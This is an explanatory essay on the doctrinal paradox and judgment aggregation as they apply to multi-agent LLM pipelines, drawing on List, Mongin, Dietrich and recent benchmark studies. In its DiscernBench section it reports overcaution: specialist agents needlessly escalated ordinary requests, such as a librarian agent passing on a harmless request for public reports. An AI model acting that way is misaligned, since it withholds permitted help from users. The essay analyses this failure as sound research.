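When both premises are true, the paradox is almost certain in a large group of moderately reliable agents. Proposition 3 in List's 2002 paper also covers the case where at least one premise is false. If r is above 0.5, the probability of the paradox then approaches zero as the group grows, because a large group almost always rejects a false premise. So if the premise-based procedure accepts R in a large group that meets the assumptions, R is almost certainly true, even when most members reject it.

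The same tendency appears with five agents and three premises. With a reliability of 0.75, every premise wins a majority while most agents reject R in 36.5 percent of cases if R is true, and in 6.1 percent if exactly one premise is false. With a reliability of 0.9, the figures are 10.1 and 0.37 percent. A conclusion can therefore be much better supported than it appears from the agents' direct votes on it. Each agent that wrongly rejects R has made at least one mistake about the premises, and voting on the premises separately lets the other agents outvote that mistake.

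In the original drug-trial table, each premise receives two yes votes and one no, but all three agents reject R. Suppose each premise has an even chance of being true before the vote, so R has a chance of one in eight. For each premise, the no cancels one yes, which leaves evidence as strong as a single agent's yes and makes the premise's probability r. If r is 0.9, the probability of R is 0.9 cubed, or 72.9 percent.

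If r is 0.75, the probability of R is only 42.2 percent. All three premises being true is still the most likely combination, since each of the next most likely ones has a probability of 14.1 percent. So the premise-based procedure picks the complete account of the trial that is most likely to have the right reasons, but a pipeline that only had to give the right yes-or-no answer about R would be right more often if it answered no. Builders therefore should not read the paradox as proof that the premise vote is correct, particularly when the group is small or its members may share the same mistake.

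### Specialists or larger panels

So far every agent has voted on every premise. A pipeline with one worker per premise gets no benefit from voting, because no other workers can outvote a mistake. If three workers with a reliability of 0.9 each judge one premise of the drug trial, the pipeline accepts a true R 72.9 percent of the time, and it accepts R 8.1 percent of the time when exactly one premise is false. A single agent with the same reliability would have the same chances if it judged all three premises. If all three workers voted on every premise, the pipeline would accept a true R 91.8 percent of the time. With one worker per premise, each would need a reliability of 0.972 to match that.

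List compares a group of n agents who all vote on every premise with the same group split equally into k specialist panels, to weigh the gains from specialising against the losses from smaller panels. The table gives the reliability that specialists must exceed for their smaller panel to judge a premise more reliably than the full group.

| Reliability before specialising | 2 premises, 50 agents | 3 premises, 51 agents | 4 premises, 52 agents |
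|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

List stresses that the required improvement is usually small. When agents are only slightly better than chance, the amount by which their reliability exceeds 0.5 has to grow by a factor of roughly the square root of k. With four premises it has to double, for example from 0.02 to about 0.04. This is because the random variation in the share of correct votes shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, and each panel has only n/k of them. The improvement is harder to achieve when agents are already good. With four premises and a starting reliability of 0.75, specialists would have to cut their error rate from 25 percent to about 9 percent.

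List's comparison keeps the number of agents fixed. That suits a committee, where a member costs the same however many premises they judge, but a pipeline's cost may depend on the number of judgments. Five agents that each judge three premises make fifteen judgments, as do fifteen workers that each judge one. At a reliability of 0.9, both arrangements accept a true R 97.5 percent of the time, so the fifteen workers would do better if specialising made them more reliable. This holds only if the additional workers make independent mistakes, which extra copies of one model may not do.

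### Agents that can judge the whole question

Much of the premise-based procedure's advantage comes from assuming that an agent's mistakes about different premises are independent, and List points out that his results depend heavily on this assumption. In the extreme case, an agent is right about all the premises or none, which rules out the paradox. Voting on the conclusion then works for any reliability above 0.5, because the agent accepts a true conclusion as often as a true premise.

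An agent may also judge R without first settling each premise. An experienced reader of clinical trials might recognise a trustworthy trial from its overall design but make mistakes when asked about randomisation alone. Under the model, an agent in the five-agent example that works through the premises accepts a true R only 72.9 percent of the time. If each agent instead judged the whole question and accepted a true R about 85 percent of the time, a vote on R would accept it as often as the premise vote does. If whole-question judgments are sufficiently more accurate than premise-by-premise ones, decomposing the question makes a pipeline less accurate.

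The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani raised six objections to how List and Pettit assess group reliability in their book *Group Agency*, but his *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012) also suggests ways to adapt their formal methods to address the problems. For a pipeline, this could mean replacing the assumed 72.9 percent with the measured reliability of whole-question judgments, and measuring how well workers judge each premise when they see only their own part of the evidence.

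## What tests of multi-agent systems show about answering in parts

Whether decomposition makes a system more accurate depends on how well its agents judge the whole question, which only a test can show. Test results for language models vary widely. In one study of 260 configurations, a multi-agent design raised the success rate on financial research by 81 percent, while another lowered it on a planning game by 70 percent. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, and some from how researchers set up the comparison.

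### What a fair comparison needs

A pipeline usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better only because it does more computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's own report of a fifteenfold increase in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when agents do the work. If a developer claims higher accuracy with that many more tokens, the gain may not come from dividing the question. A fair test gives the single agent the same number of tokens, for example by letting it think longer or answer several times and vote.

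The multi-agent system and the single agent also need the same evidence. If several workers search the web while the single agent has to stop after a few pages, the test mostly compares how much each side read.

The pipeline should also write its own subquestions. If researchers supply them, the test excludes any mistakes an orchestrator could make in dividing the task.

### When researchers supply the subquestions

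In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that the models had assembled from parts. In an appendix, they compare three sets of results on the same kinds of test question. In the first, an initial model trained only on simple cases answered each question whole. In the second, the same model answered the subquestions separately, and a rule joined its answers. In the third, the model again answered each question whole, after several rounds of training on assembled answers.

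In two of the tasks, very small models built for the purpose had to find routes through connected rooms or add long numbers. In a third, a model with two billion parameters wrote command lines that apply several text-processing steps in order. The last task was MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. For instance, to say when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, a model must first identify that person as King George III.

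| Task | Initial model, whole question | Initial model, in parts | Trained model, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through 2–13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Sums of 8–23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Lines of 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| MuSiQue, 2 facts (9B model) | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue, 3 facts (9B model) | 39.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| MuSiQue, 4 facts (9B model) | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |

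The initial model did better on every task when it answered in parts, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers supplied a correct decomposition and allowed one model call per subquestion, and the initial model had practised only single steps or short cases. The last column shows how much this limited practice mattered. After training on assembled answers, the model did far better on whole questions, and on the long sums and the four-fact questions it did better than the initial model had in parts.

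Sums done in parts score low for a different reason. The rule splits both numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the results side by side, which works only if no block carries a digit into the next. Only 23.3 percent of the test sums meet that condition, and the assembled answer was right for 23.2 percent of all test sums.

Shin and colleagues also prove that assembled answers are more accurate than direct ones whenever ε + ξ < d, where ε is the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong, ξ is the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even from correct subanswers, and d is the chance that the direct answer is wrong. Unlike the Condorcet calculations, this result does not require mistakes on different parts to be independent. For lines of two commands, ε was at most 9.1 percent, ξ was zero, and d was about 92 percent. A builder can estimate all three from a sample of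 questions with known answers.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model gets a question wrong even though it answers all the subquestions correctly. A large gap favours a pipeline, since the model can answer each subquestion and fails only when it has to combine the answers itself.

The initial model in the command-line test wrote 118 of 119 single commands correctly but only 5.2 percent of the longer lines. Much of this gap came from its training on single commands, which led it to answer about 70 percent of multi-step instructions with just one command. After one round of training on two-command lines, it wrote the right number of commands at most lengths.

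On MuSiQue, the advantage of answering in parts was smallest for the largest model. The table shows the initial model's accuracy when answering in parts minus its accuracy when answering whole questions, in percentage points.

| Model size | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 28.1 | 24.9 | 15.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 26.5 | 25.9 | 12.5 |
| 9 billion parameters | 20.3 | 16.5 | 5.6 |

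All three models are small, so these figures don't show how large the gap still is in the strongest current systems. They suggest that a builder should repeat the comparison after switching to a better model, since a decomposition that helped the old model may not help the new one enough to be worth using.

### Results with equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also uses MuSiQue, along with a second question set, FRAMES, but gives every system the same budget of thinking tokens. It tests models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families and five multi-agent designs, one of which works on subtasks in parallel. The single agent matched or beat all five designs, except when it had become poor enough at using the text in front of it. The paper attributes many reported multi-agent gains to extra computation and to differences in how well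 agents use their context.

This seems to contradict the MuSiQue results above, where answering in parts did better for all three model sizes. But those runs used supplied subquestions, extra calls and an initial model with little practice on whole questions. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these advantages mattered most.

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in which an agent has to use tools and respond to what it finds. Their centralized design is the closest of the four multi-agent designs to a decomposition pipeline because it uses an orchestrator and workers. The independent design joins the agents' outputs end to end without comparing them. In the other two designs, agents exchange messages with one another.

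Across all six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 46.6 percent of the time, the centralized design 46.3 percent and the independent design 37.0 percent. The researchers say they matched the reasoning budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, but other figures in the paper conflict with this. The centralized design had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent, so with almost the same success rate, it must have used about three times as many tokens. The multi-agent results may therefore be somewhat too favourable.

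### Tasks that divide well and tasks that do not

The near-tie in the overall figures hides large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
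| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, one worker could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and together they covered more sources than a single agent searching step by step.

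In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. The messages between the agents used tokens that a single agent could have used for planning. All four multi-agent designs did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent on PlanCraft.

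Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. The single agent's success rate was below that level on financial analysis and above it on PlanCraft and software repair. A low rate does not guarantee that adding agents will help. The rate on Terminal-Bench was also below 45 percent, and the centralized design still did worse there.

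The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker than the 45 percent figure suggests. The threshold depends on a statistical interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents. The researchers no longer treated that interaction as confirmed after accounting for their data coming from only six benchmarks. The threshold did give the right prediction for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, but each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on these two benchmarks, so a typical success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

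If such a threshold exists, decomposition will stop helping on more tasks as models improve. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models probably exceed 45 percent on more of these tasks.

The researchers also compared mixtures of strong and weak models on web research. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. For builders who use an orchestrator, this suggests spending more on the workers, at least for tasks of this type. The researchers also argue that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once there are more than three or four, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven in their test.

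### Failures in splitting, answering and combining

Kim and colleagues classify errors with a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in three broad groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failed verification. Specification failures correspond roughly to splitting the task badly. Misalignment appears when agents pass work to one another, and failed verification leaves a wrong answer uncorrected when their results are combined.

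The PlanCraft workers could carry out their instructions perfectly and still waste most of the budget, because the task had been split badly. An orchestrator can also prevent errors. In the centralized design, agents failed to use information already established in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 percent. Contradictions fell to 9.1 percent from a baseline of 12.3 to 18.7 percent. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8 percent of cases in the centralized design and 12.4 percent in the hybrid design, where workers reported to an orchestrator and also talked to each other.

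The study's best-known figures on errors are that independent agents amplify them 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run, not counts of wrong answers. By the overall success rates, independent agents failed only about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and the centralized design failed about as often as one. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs, this measure of amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance.

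Shin and colleagues can separate errors in answering the parts from errors in combining them more cleanly, because they know the correct answer to each part. In the route and command-line tasks, the joining rule is always valid, so every wrong assembled answer contained at least one wrong part. For sums of up to nine digits, with no filter to remove those with carries between blocks, the rule caused almost all the errors. 60.9 percent of the assembled answers were wrong, and 60.8 percent would have been wrong even if every part had been correct.

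On MuSiQue, the model's last step is to answer the original question given its earlier answers, so this step involves both answering and combining. For two-fact questions, 83 to 88 percent of the wrong assembled answers had their first error at this step. For four-fact questions, the share was 39 to 48 percent because there were more earlier steps where an error could occur.

Accuracy on the main question also does not reflect errors that leave the final answer correct. Among assembled answers to four-fact questions, between 31 and 37 percent were correct even though at least one step differed from the reference answer, and these made up more than half of all the correct answers. Some of these steps may only have been worded differently, since the researchers required an exact match, but in other cases the system will have reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. If a pipeline stores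 its subanswers, they should therefore be checked separately, even when its final answers score well.

### Whether the workers agree with the result

Accuracy tests usually record the system's answer and whether it was right, but not the workers' own views on the main question. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) comes close to recording both the system's answer and the workers' views. Its 2,400 test cases are based on incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. Each contains a request that the system must accept, refuse or pass to a higher authority.

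Eight models handled the cases in three ways. In the direct version, one agent decided. In the second, one agent judged whether the request broke a policy, concealed a harm or needed oversight, and another agent then decided. In the third, a separate specialist judged each of these criteria before the final decision. Each specialist saw the whole case, judged its own criterion and recommended a decision. If the specialists disagreed, they could read each other's reasons and revise their views.

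Average accuracy was 59.1 percent for the direct version, 59.9 percent with one agent judging all the criteria and 55.5 percent with three specialists. The specialists lowered accuracy for six models and raised it for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the only two models whose direct accuracy was below 45 percent. The agreement with the earlier threshold may be a coincidence, because the tasks are very different and each configuration ran only once.

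Much of the loss came from passing decisions upwards unnecessarily. Among cases that did not call for this, the direct version did it in 3.8 percent, one agent judging all the criteria in 15.8 percent, and three specialists in 28.3 percent. The researchers had fixed the criteria in advance, and each specialist was looking for a reason not to comply, so dividing the work differently might not have this effect.

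In one case, an analyst asked a librarian to find public reports on transport security. The policy and harm specialists found no problem and recommended helping. The oversight specialist thought the subject required a higher authority, and the final agent passed the request on. Sheshanarayana and Magar call this pattern Minority-Signal Override and attribute it mainly to how the final agent combines the recommendations.

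A premise-based procedure would produce the same decision by design. If the librarian may help only when there is no policy, harm or oversight problem, it cannot help once the oversight specialist finds that oversight is needed, whatever the other specialists recommend. The mistake would then be the oversight specialist's, and no other worker voted on that premise. This explanation does not fit every model. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 80.5 percent of requests that only one specialist recommended accepting.

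The researchers also replaced the final agent with a majority vote on the specialists' first recommendations, which is in effect a conclusion-based procedure. Accuracy rose for six of the eight models, and the average rate of unnecessary escalation fell to about 14.7 percent. But these figures exclude cases without a clear majority, up to 491 for one model. In a separate comparison limited to cases where specialists disagreed, the final agent was more accurate than the majority for all eight models, so it is unclear from this benchmark which method is better.

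The published rates imply that only one of the three specialists had recommended the final decision in about 6 percent of all cases for Llama-3.2-3B, 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 percent for Qwen-2.5-32B. In these cases, the other two specialists had seen all the evidence and recommended something else. Their assigned roles may have influenced those recommendations, so asking the same model without a role would be a better test of what it endorses.

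DiscernBench does not measure how often the system made a decision that no specialist recommended, which would be the equivalent of the drug-trial example. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Shin and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the models accepted the assembled answers. In the command-line test, the assembled answer was correct and the same model's direct answer was wrong in at least 89.7 percent of cases. But a model that could not write the correct line might still have accepted it when shown it.

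## Who supplies the rule that joins the subanswers

Correct subanswers can still produce a wrong final answer if the connection rule is wrong. In the addition test by Shin and colleagues, a model could add every pair of blocks correctly and still get the wrong total, because the connection rule ignored carried digits. The researchers had chosen that rule and knew where it failed. In other pipelines, the rule can come from an outside authority, the user, the orchestrator or a vote among the agents, and its faults may be harder to see.

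### Four sources of the rule

Statutes, contracts and clinical guidelines are rules from an outside authority. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, explains that legal doctrine fixes the issues a case raises and determines how the answers on them lead to a decision. The warranty terms do the same in the washing machine example. But a court must first decide which part of the law applies, and an orchestrator must likewise decide which rule applies. If the manufacturer has separate terms for business customers, the workers could answer both subquestions correctly while the orchestrator applies the wrong document.

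Even in court, the rule is not always fixed in advance. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) notes that judges in British and US common law can revise the doctrine in view of the case before them. If a hospital tells a pipeline to apply a guideline, the pipeline has no authority to revise it and can only report that the guideline seems to give a bad answer.

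The user is the best source of the rule when the question depends on what the user wants. Someone looking for a flat, for example, can set a maximum rent and commute. But users may leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. They may also lack the knowledge to write the rule. A hospital manager may know what the hospital needs from a drug without knowing what makes a trial reliable.

When neither a text nor the user provides a rule, the orchestrator usually writes one for the question at hand, and nobody asks the workers whether they accept it. Mongin describes a similar situation in law, where three judges decide separately and a fourth later has to work from their rulings. The fourth judge can follow either their verdicts or their answers on the issues. An orchestrator whose workers saw only their own subquestions has no verdicts to follow, so it can reach a final answer only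 by applying its rule to their subanswers.

The agents could also vote to approve a proposed rule or to choose among several. Kornhauser and Sager favoured a similar vote in courts on whether to decide by the issues or by the case as a whole. But an agent has to know the main question to judge a rule, so a builder who wants to keep the workers isolated would need a separate panel for this vote.

### The air-pollution example

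Whoever supplies the rule usually also decides which propositions count as premises. List shows how much this can matter with an expert committee that reports on air pollution in a city. The experts judge three propositions:

- p: The average level of particle pollution exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre.
- If p then q: If the average level exceeds 50 micrograms, residents have a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease.
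- q: Residents have a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee can vote on any two of these propositions and derive its view on the third. Each choice leads to a different report.

| The committee votes on | p | If p then q | q |
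|---|---|---|---|
| p and "if p then q" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts (derived) |
| p and q | Accepts | Rejects (derived) | Rejects |
| "If p then q" and q | Rejects (derived) | Accepts | Rejects |

List considers p and "if p then q" the natural premises here. Settling p takes air measurements, settling "if p then q" takes knowledge of human physiology, and q combines the two. But he warns that other questions may have no natural choice of premises. An orchestrator might reasonably send the air measurements to one worker and hospital admissions to another, which makes p and q the premises. It would then conclude from the same experts' views that pollution at this level does not raise the risk.

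In a footnote, List adds that p and "if p then q" do not always determine whether q is true. If p is false, q can still be true, because something other than particles may raise the risk. Expert 3 rejects p and accepts "if p then q", but these judgments do not imply that q is false. List therefore says that the committee may need stronger premises. It could, for instance, replace "if p then q" with "q if and only if p". All three experts would vote on this as they did on the weaker version, so the committee would still accept q. But the stronger statement is harder to defend, since it rules out every other cause. A pipeline that finds low particle levels and reports that residents face no higher risk relies on the stronger statement, even if no one wrote it down.

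### How far the choice of premises can move the answer

Even when everyone agrees on the rule, there can be several ways to divide it into subquestions. In *Agenda Manipulation Under Doctrinal Paradox* (2026), Miyashita works out how much the choice of division can change the result. In his example, a defendant is guilty if the contract required an action and the defendant did not perform it, or if the defendant forged the contract.

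| | Action required | Not performed | Forgery | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the judges vote directly on guilt, they convict by two to one. If they vote separately on the three premises, they acquit, because only the first premise passes. They could also vote on two combined propositions, "the contract required the action and the defendant did not perform it" and "the defendant forged the contract". Each proposition gets one vote, so the judges acquit again. Or they could restate the same rule as two conditions that must both hold, "the contract required the action or the defendant forged the contract" and "the defendant either did not perform the action or forged the contract". The first condition passes with three votes and the second with two, so the judges convict.

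Miyashita proves that the last two divisions are the extremes. If the rule is written as a set of "or" statements that must all hold, and the group votes on each statement, the group says yes whenever it would under any other division. If the rule is written as a set of "and" statements, at least one of which must hold, the group says no whenever it would under any other division. The result also applies when judges can partly accept or partly reject a proposition. In a version that allowed this, the four divisions above gave four different answers, from full acceptance of guilt to full rejection.

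When a rule joins its premises only with "and", as in the drug trial, separate votes on the premises favour R most and a direct vote on R favours it least. Miyashita's earlier *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* (2021) shows that this is the only type of rule for which the premise-based procedure always accepts the conclusion when the conclusion-based one does. Combining only some of the premises can be enough to reverse the answer. Suppose the orchestrator puts randomisation and benefit into one subquestion and asks whether the researchers properly randomised the trial and found a large enough benefit. Agents 1 and 2 each reject one half, so both answer no, and the pipeline now rejects R. Combining two short subquestions to save a model call could therefore reverse the answer unintentionally.

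A builder can use the theorem as a test by giving the same panel the two extreme divisions. If both produce the same answer, every other division of that rule would too. The test requires every agent to judge every proposition and the pipeline to count all the votes in the same way, so it does not work when a different worker decides each subquestion. Rules that contain "not" need further conditions.

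### When the agents vote on the rule

Gerald Gaus (2012), in *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, contrasts List and Pettit's approach, which relies on deliberately designed procedures, with an ecological one inspired by Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer. He notes that List and Pettit generally favour premise-based decisions, with qualifications. A group can make such decisions without first agreeing on the connection rule, because the rule can itself be a premise. In the air-pollution committee, for example, "if p then q" is one of the premises, and expert 2 rejects it.

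Voting can settle a disagreement about whether a given rule is true. It helps less when members disagree about which propositions to consider, because someone has to draw up the list before anyone can vote. In a pipeline the orchestrator usually draws up the list, so a vote by the workers limits its control over the rule but doesn't remove it.

Voting a rule down does not supply another one, and in standard logic it can force an odd verdict. "R if and only if P and Q" is false exactly when one side is true and the other false, so a court that rejected this rule and also found that the defendant had not done the forbidden thing would have to hold the defendant liable. Dietrich and Mongin prefer to read the doctrine as a statement about what the defendant would owe if the premises were true, or about what the law requires. On either reading, rejecting the rule leaves liability open. A pipeline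 should likewise leave the answer open when a rule is rejected, and either stop or ask for a new rule.

Mongin also doubts that a court should treat legal doctrine like a factual claim. He asks whether ordinary logic can represent it, whether the court should settle it by the same kind of vote as the facts, and whether it is a proposition or a command. These doubts also apply to some pipelines. The warranty terms bind the manufacturer whatever the workers think of them, so a vote could at most settle how to interpret them. The link between pollution and disease, however, is a claim about the world, and experts can sensibly vote on it.

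A vote on the rule also creates logical links between the premises. Dietrich and Mongin study procedures that meet two requirements:

- The group's view on each premise depends only on the members' views on that premise.
- The group accepts every proposition, whether premise or conclusion, that all members accept.

A theorem for groups of three or more shows that if the premises are linked closely enough, directly or through other propositions, and the group must take a consistent view on everything, then one fixed member decides every premise. If the group may leave questions open, it accepts a premise exactly when every member of a fixed set accepts it.

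In the breach-of-contract case, the links are too weak for the theorem to apply as long as all judges take the rule for granted, and majority votes on P and Q meet both requirements. If the court also votes on the rule as a third premise, read in the standard logical way, the links are strong enough. Majority voting then fails, as in the earlier case where agent 1 rejected P1, agent 2 rejected P2 and agent 3 rejected the rule. Reading the rule differently helps only a little, because majority voting still fails, as does any other procedure that treats all the premises and the rule alike. A builder who lets the agents vote on the rule therefore loses the two-premise guarantee that at least one agent accepts the conclusion, unless the vote on the rule must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity will sometimes leave the pipeline with no rule to apply.

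With three premises, similar trouble arises even if everyone accepts the rule. Suppose nine agents judge the drug trial, and the pipeline needs seven votes to accept or to reject a premise. Two agents reject only P1, two reject only P2, and five reject only P3. The pipeline accepts P1 and P2 but leaves P3 open, so it also leaves R open. Yet all nine agents reject R. Having accepted P1 and P2, the pipeline could reject R only by rejecting P3, which would take two more votes than the five it has.

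Assigning logically linked premises to separate workers is also risky. In standard logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true, so if one worker rejects p and another rejects "if p then q", their answers contradict each other. Majority voting among consistent experts cannot produce this contradiction, because every expert who rejects "if p then q" accepts p. The builder can avoid it by asking about a causal claim instead, such as whether pollution at that level would raise the risk. A worker can deny that claim even if the actual level is low.

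Dietrich and Mongin also show how a group can reject a rule that all its members accept. All three judges in the contract case accept the contract rule. If the court votes on P, Q and R and derives its view of the rule from the results, it accepts P and Q but rejects R, so it has to reject the rule. An orchestrator that collects both subanswers and whole-question judgments, then changes the rule whenever the two conflict, could make the same mistake.

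### Three honest mistakes in the drug-trial rule

A rule can also be wrong without any manipulation or disagreement. Suppose the workers answer every subquestion about the drug trial correctly, and the orchestrator, doing its best, chooses the rule that R is true if and only if P1, P2 and P3 are all true.

The first possible mistake is a missing premise. The researchers properly randomised the trial, the benefit is large and it carries over to patients over 70, but the drug causes serious bleeding in that age group. The pipeline accepts R because no subquestion covered harm. Adding workers or raising the thresholds for P1, P2 and P3 cannot correct this, since all three premises are true. The worker who judged the benefit may have read the bleeding figures but had no reason to report them.

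The orchestrator may also treat a consideration as a necessary condition. Suppose the doctors could guess which treatment a few patients would receive. A strict worker correctly says that P1 is false, and the pipeline rejects R. But if the benefit is far larger than such a flaw could produce, the trial still supports giving the drug. The flaw should have reduced confidence in the result, which a yes-or-no premise can't express. Each strict condition the orchestrator adds, however cautious it looks, gives the pipeline another way to reject a sound trial.

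A third mistake is to overlook another way to reach the conclusion. Suppose older patients respond differently to the drug, so the worker on P3 correctly answers that the overall result does not carry over to them. But the trial also included a large group of patients over 70, who benefited even more than the others. Their results support R, yet the pipeline rejects it because its rule requires P3. The orchestrator was right that R is true if the three premises are true, but it should not have added "only if". A committee would make the same mistake if it treated low particle levels as proof that residents face no higher risk.

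| Mistake | Pipeline's answer on R | Right answer | Better rule: R is true if and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Yes | No | P1, P2 and P3 are true and the benefit outweighs the harm |
| Consideration treated as necessary | No | Yes | P2 and P3 are true and any flaw in randomisation is too small to explain the benefit |
| Missing route | No | Yes | P1 is true, and either P2 and P3 are true or the older patients' own results show a large enough benefit |

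### Who can check the rule

| Source | What someone can check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside authority | Whether the pipeline chose the right text and applied it correctly | Anyone can compare the wording; a lawyer or clinician can judge whether the text applies |
| User | Whether the rule matches what the user wants | The user, with an expert for any factual claims in it |
| Orchestrator | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | A subject expert or a separate model that sees the main question |
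| Agents by vote | Which agents accepted the rule and why others objected | Anyone with the voting record, though judging the objections may take an expert |

A faithful copy of a guideline repeats any mistakes in the guideline. Comparing the two texts will not reveal these mistakes, and only the body that issued the guideline can change it. A user can check a rule only if the pipeline shows it to them, ideally before the workers start, when the rule is still easy to correct.

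A rule supplied by the orchestrator needs the closest check, because readers have no independent text to compare it with. The orchestrator should write the rule down before any subanswers arrive. Otherwise it could pick premises that produce a convenient conclusion, as the air-pollution committee could, and a reader would see only a consistent argument.

To check a rule that joins its premises with "and", a reviewer can first ask whether the conclusion could be false even if every premise were true. In the drug trial, this question would reveal the bleeding risk. The reviewer can then ask, for each premise, whether the conclusion could still be true if only that premise were false. Asking this about P1 would show that the condition on randomisation is too strict, and asking it about P3 would show that the rule overlooks the older patients' own results, which could also support the conclusion.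 A rule with three premises needs four questions, and one with ten needs eleven. The reviewer can ask them all without seeing the workers' answers, but must know enough medicine to think of the bleeding risk.

Agents that vote on the rule can answer the same questions, and their objections are often more useful than the vote count. If one agent mentions bleeding, it has found a fault even if eight others approve the rule. But agents that are copies of one model may all miss the bleeding, so a clinician who has treated patients with similar drugs should still read the rule.

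## What a subquestion loses when its context is removed

The worker that judges P2, the premise that the benefit is large enough to matter, may understand it differently from the clinician who approved the drug-trial rule. Suppose the trial found that the drug reduces strokes over five years from 4 in every 100 patients to 3. The orchestrator gives a worker these figures and asks only whether the benefit is large enough to matter. If the worker imagines a cheap pill for a whole country, preventing one stroke per 100 people is a large benefit, and the worker answers yes. But the hospital's patients over 70 already take several medicines, and its doctors would add another only if it prevented at least two strokes per 100 patients, so P2 is false by their standard.

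Missing context can also change what a word means. A worker that reads "matter" as "be more than a chance result" will check the statistics and never consider whether the difference is worth having. Either way, the worker may judge its own version of P2 correctly, and the pipeline then treats the answer as if it settled the hospital's version. Adding workers doesn't help, because five workers with the same loose standard will agree with one another, and if their standards differ, a majority vote combines answers to different questions.

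### Three kinds of independence

Factored cognition relies on workers that are independent of one another and of the whole, but "independent" can refer to three different properties.

| Property | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical independence of premises | Every combination of true and false premises is possible | Look for a combination that contradicts itself |
| Statistical independence of errors | Given the truth, one worker's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely | Compare the workers' mistakes on questions with known answers |
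| Context independence of a judgment | A worker gives the same answer whether or not it sees the main question | Ask the same subquestion with and without the main question |

The premises of the drug trial are logically independent, since a badly randomised trial can report a large benefit or a small one. Workers can still make correlated mistakes about them. Two copies of one model that misread the same kind of table, for example, will tend to be wrong about the same trials. Workers whose mistakes are unrelated may still lack context independence. The worker on P2 lacks it if learning about the hospital's patients changes its answer.

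An isolated worker answers without seeing the main question and might answer differently if it saw it, so isolation does not make its judgment context-independent. If the two answers differ, the isolated one may be better because the main question biased the other, or worse because the worker lacked something the main question would have supplied.

### The case for hiding the main question

A worker that does not know what conclusion its answer will support cannot bend the answer towards it, as people often do when they know the conclusion. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, asked people to judge one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, each a claim followed by a reason. People rated arguments as sounder when they already believed the claim. In the first experiment, their beliefs did not predict how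 well they could tell sound arguments from unsound ones, which suggests that belief raised their ratings of both. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports on three more experiments, in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluations more than argument quality did.

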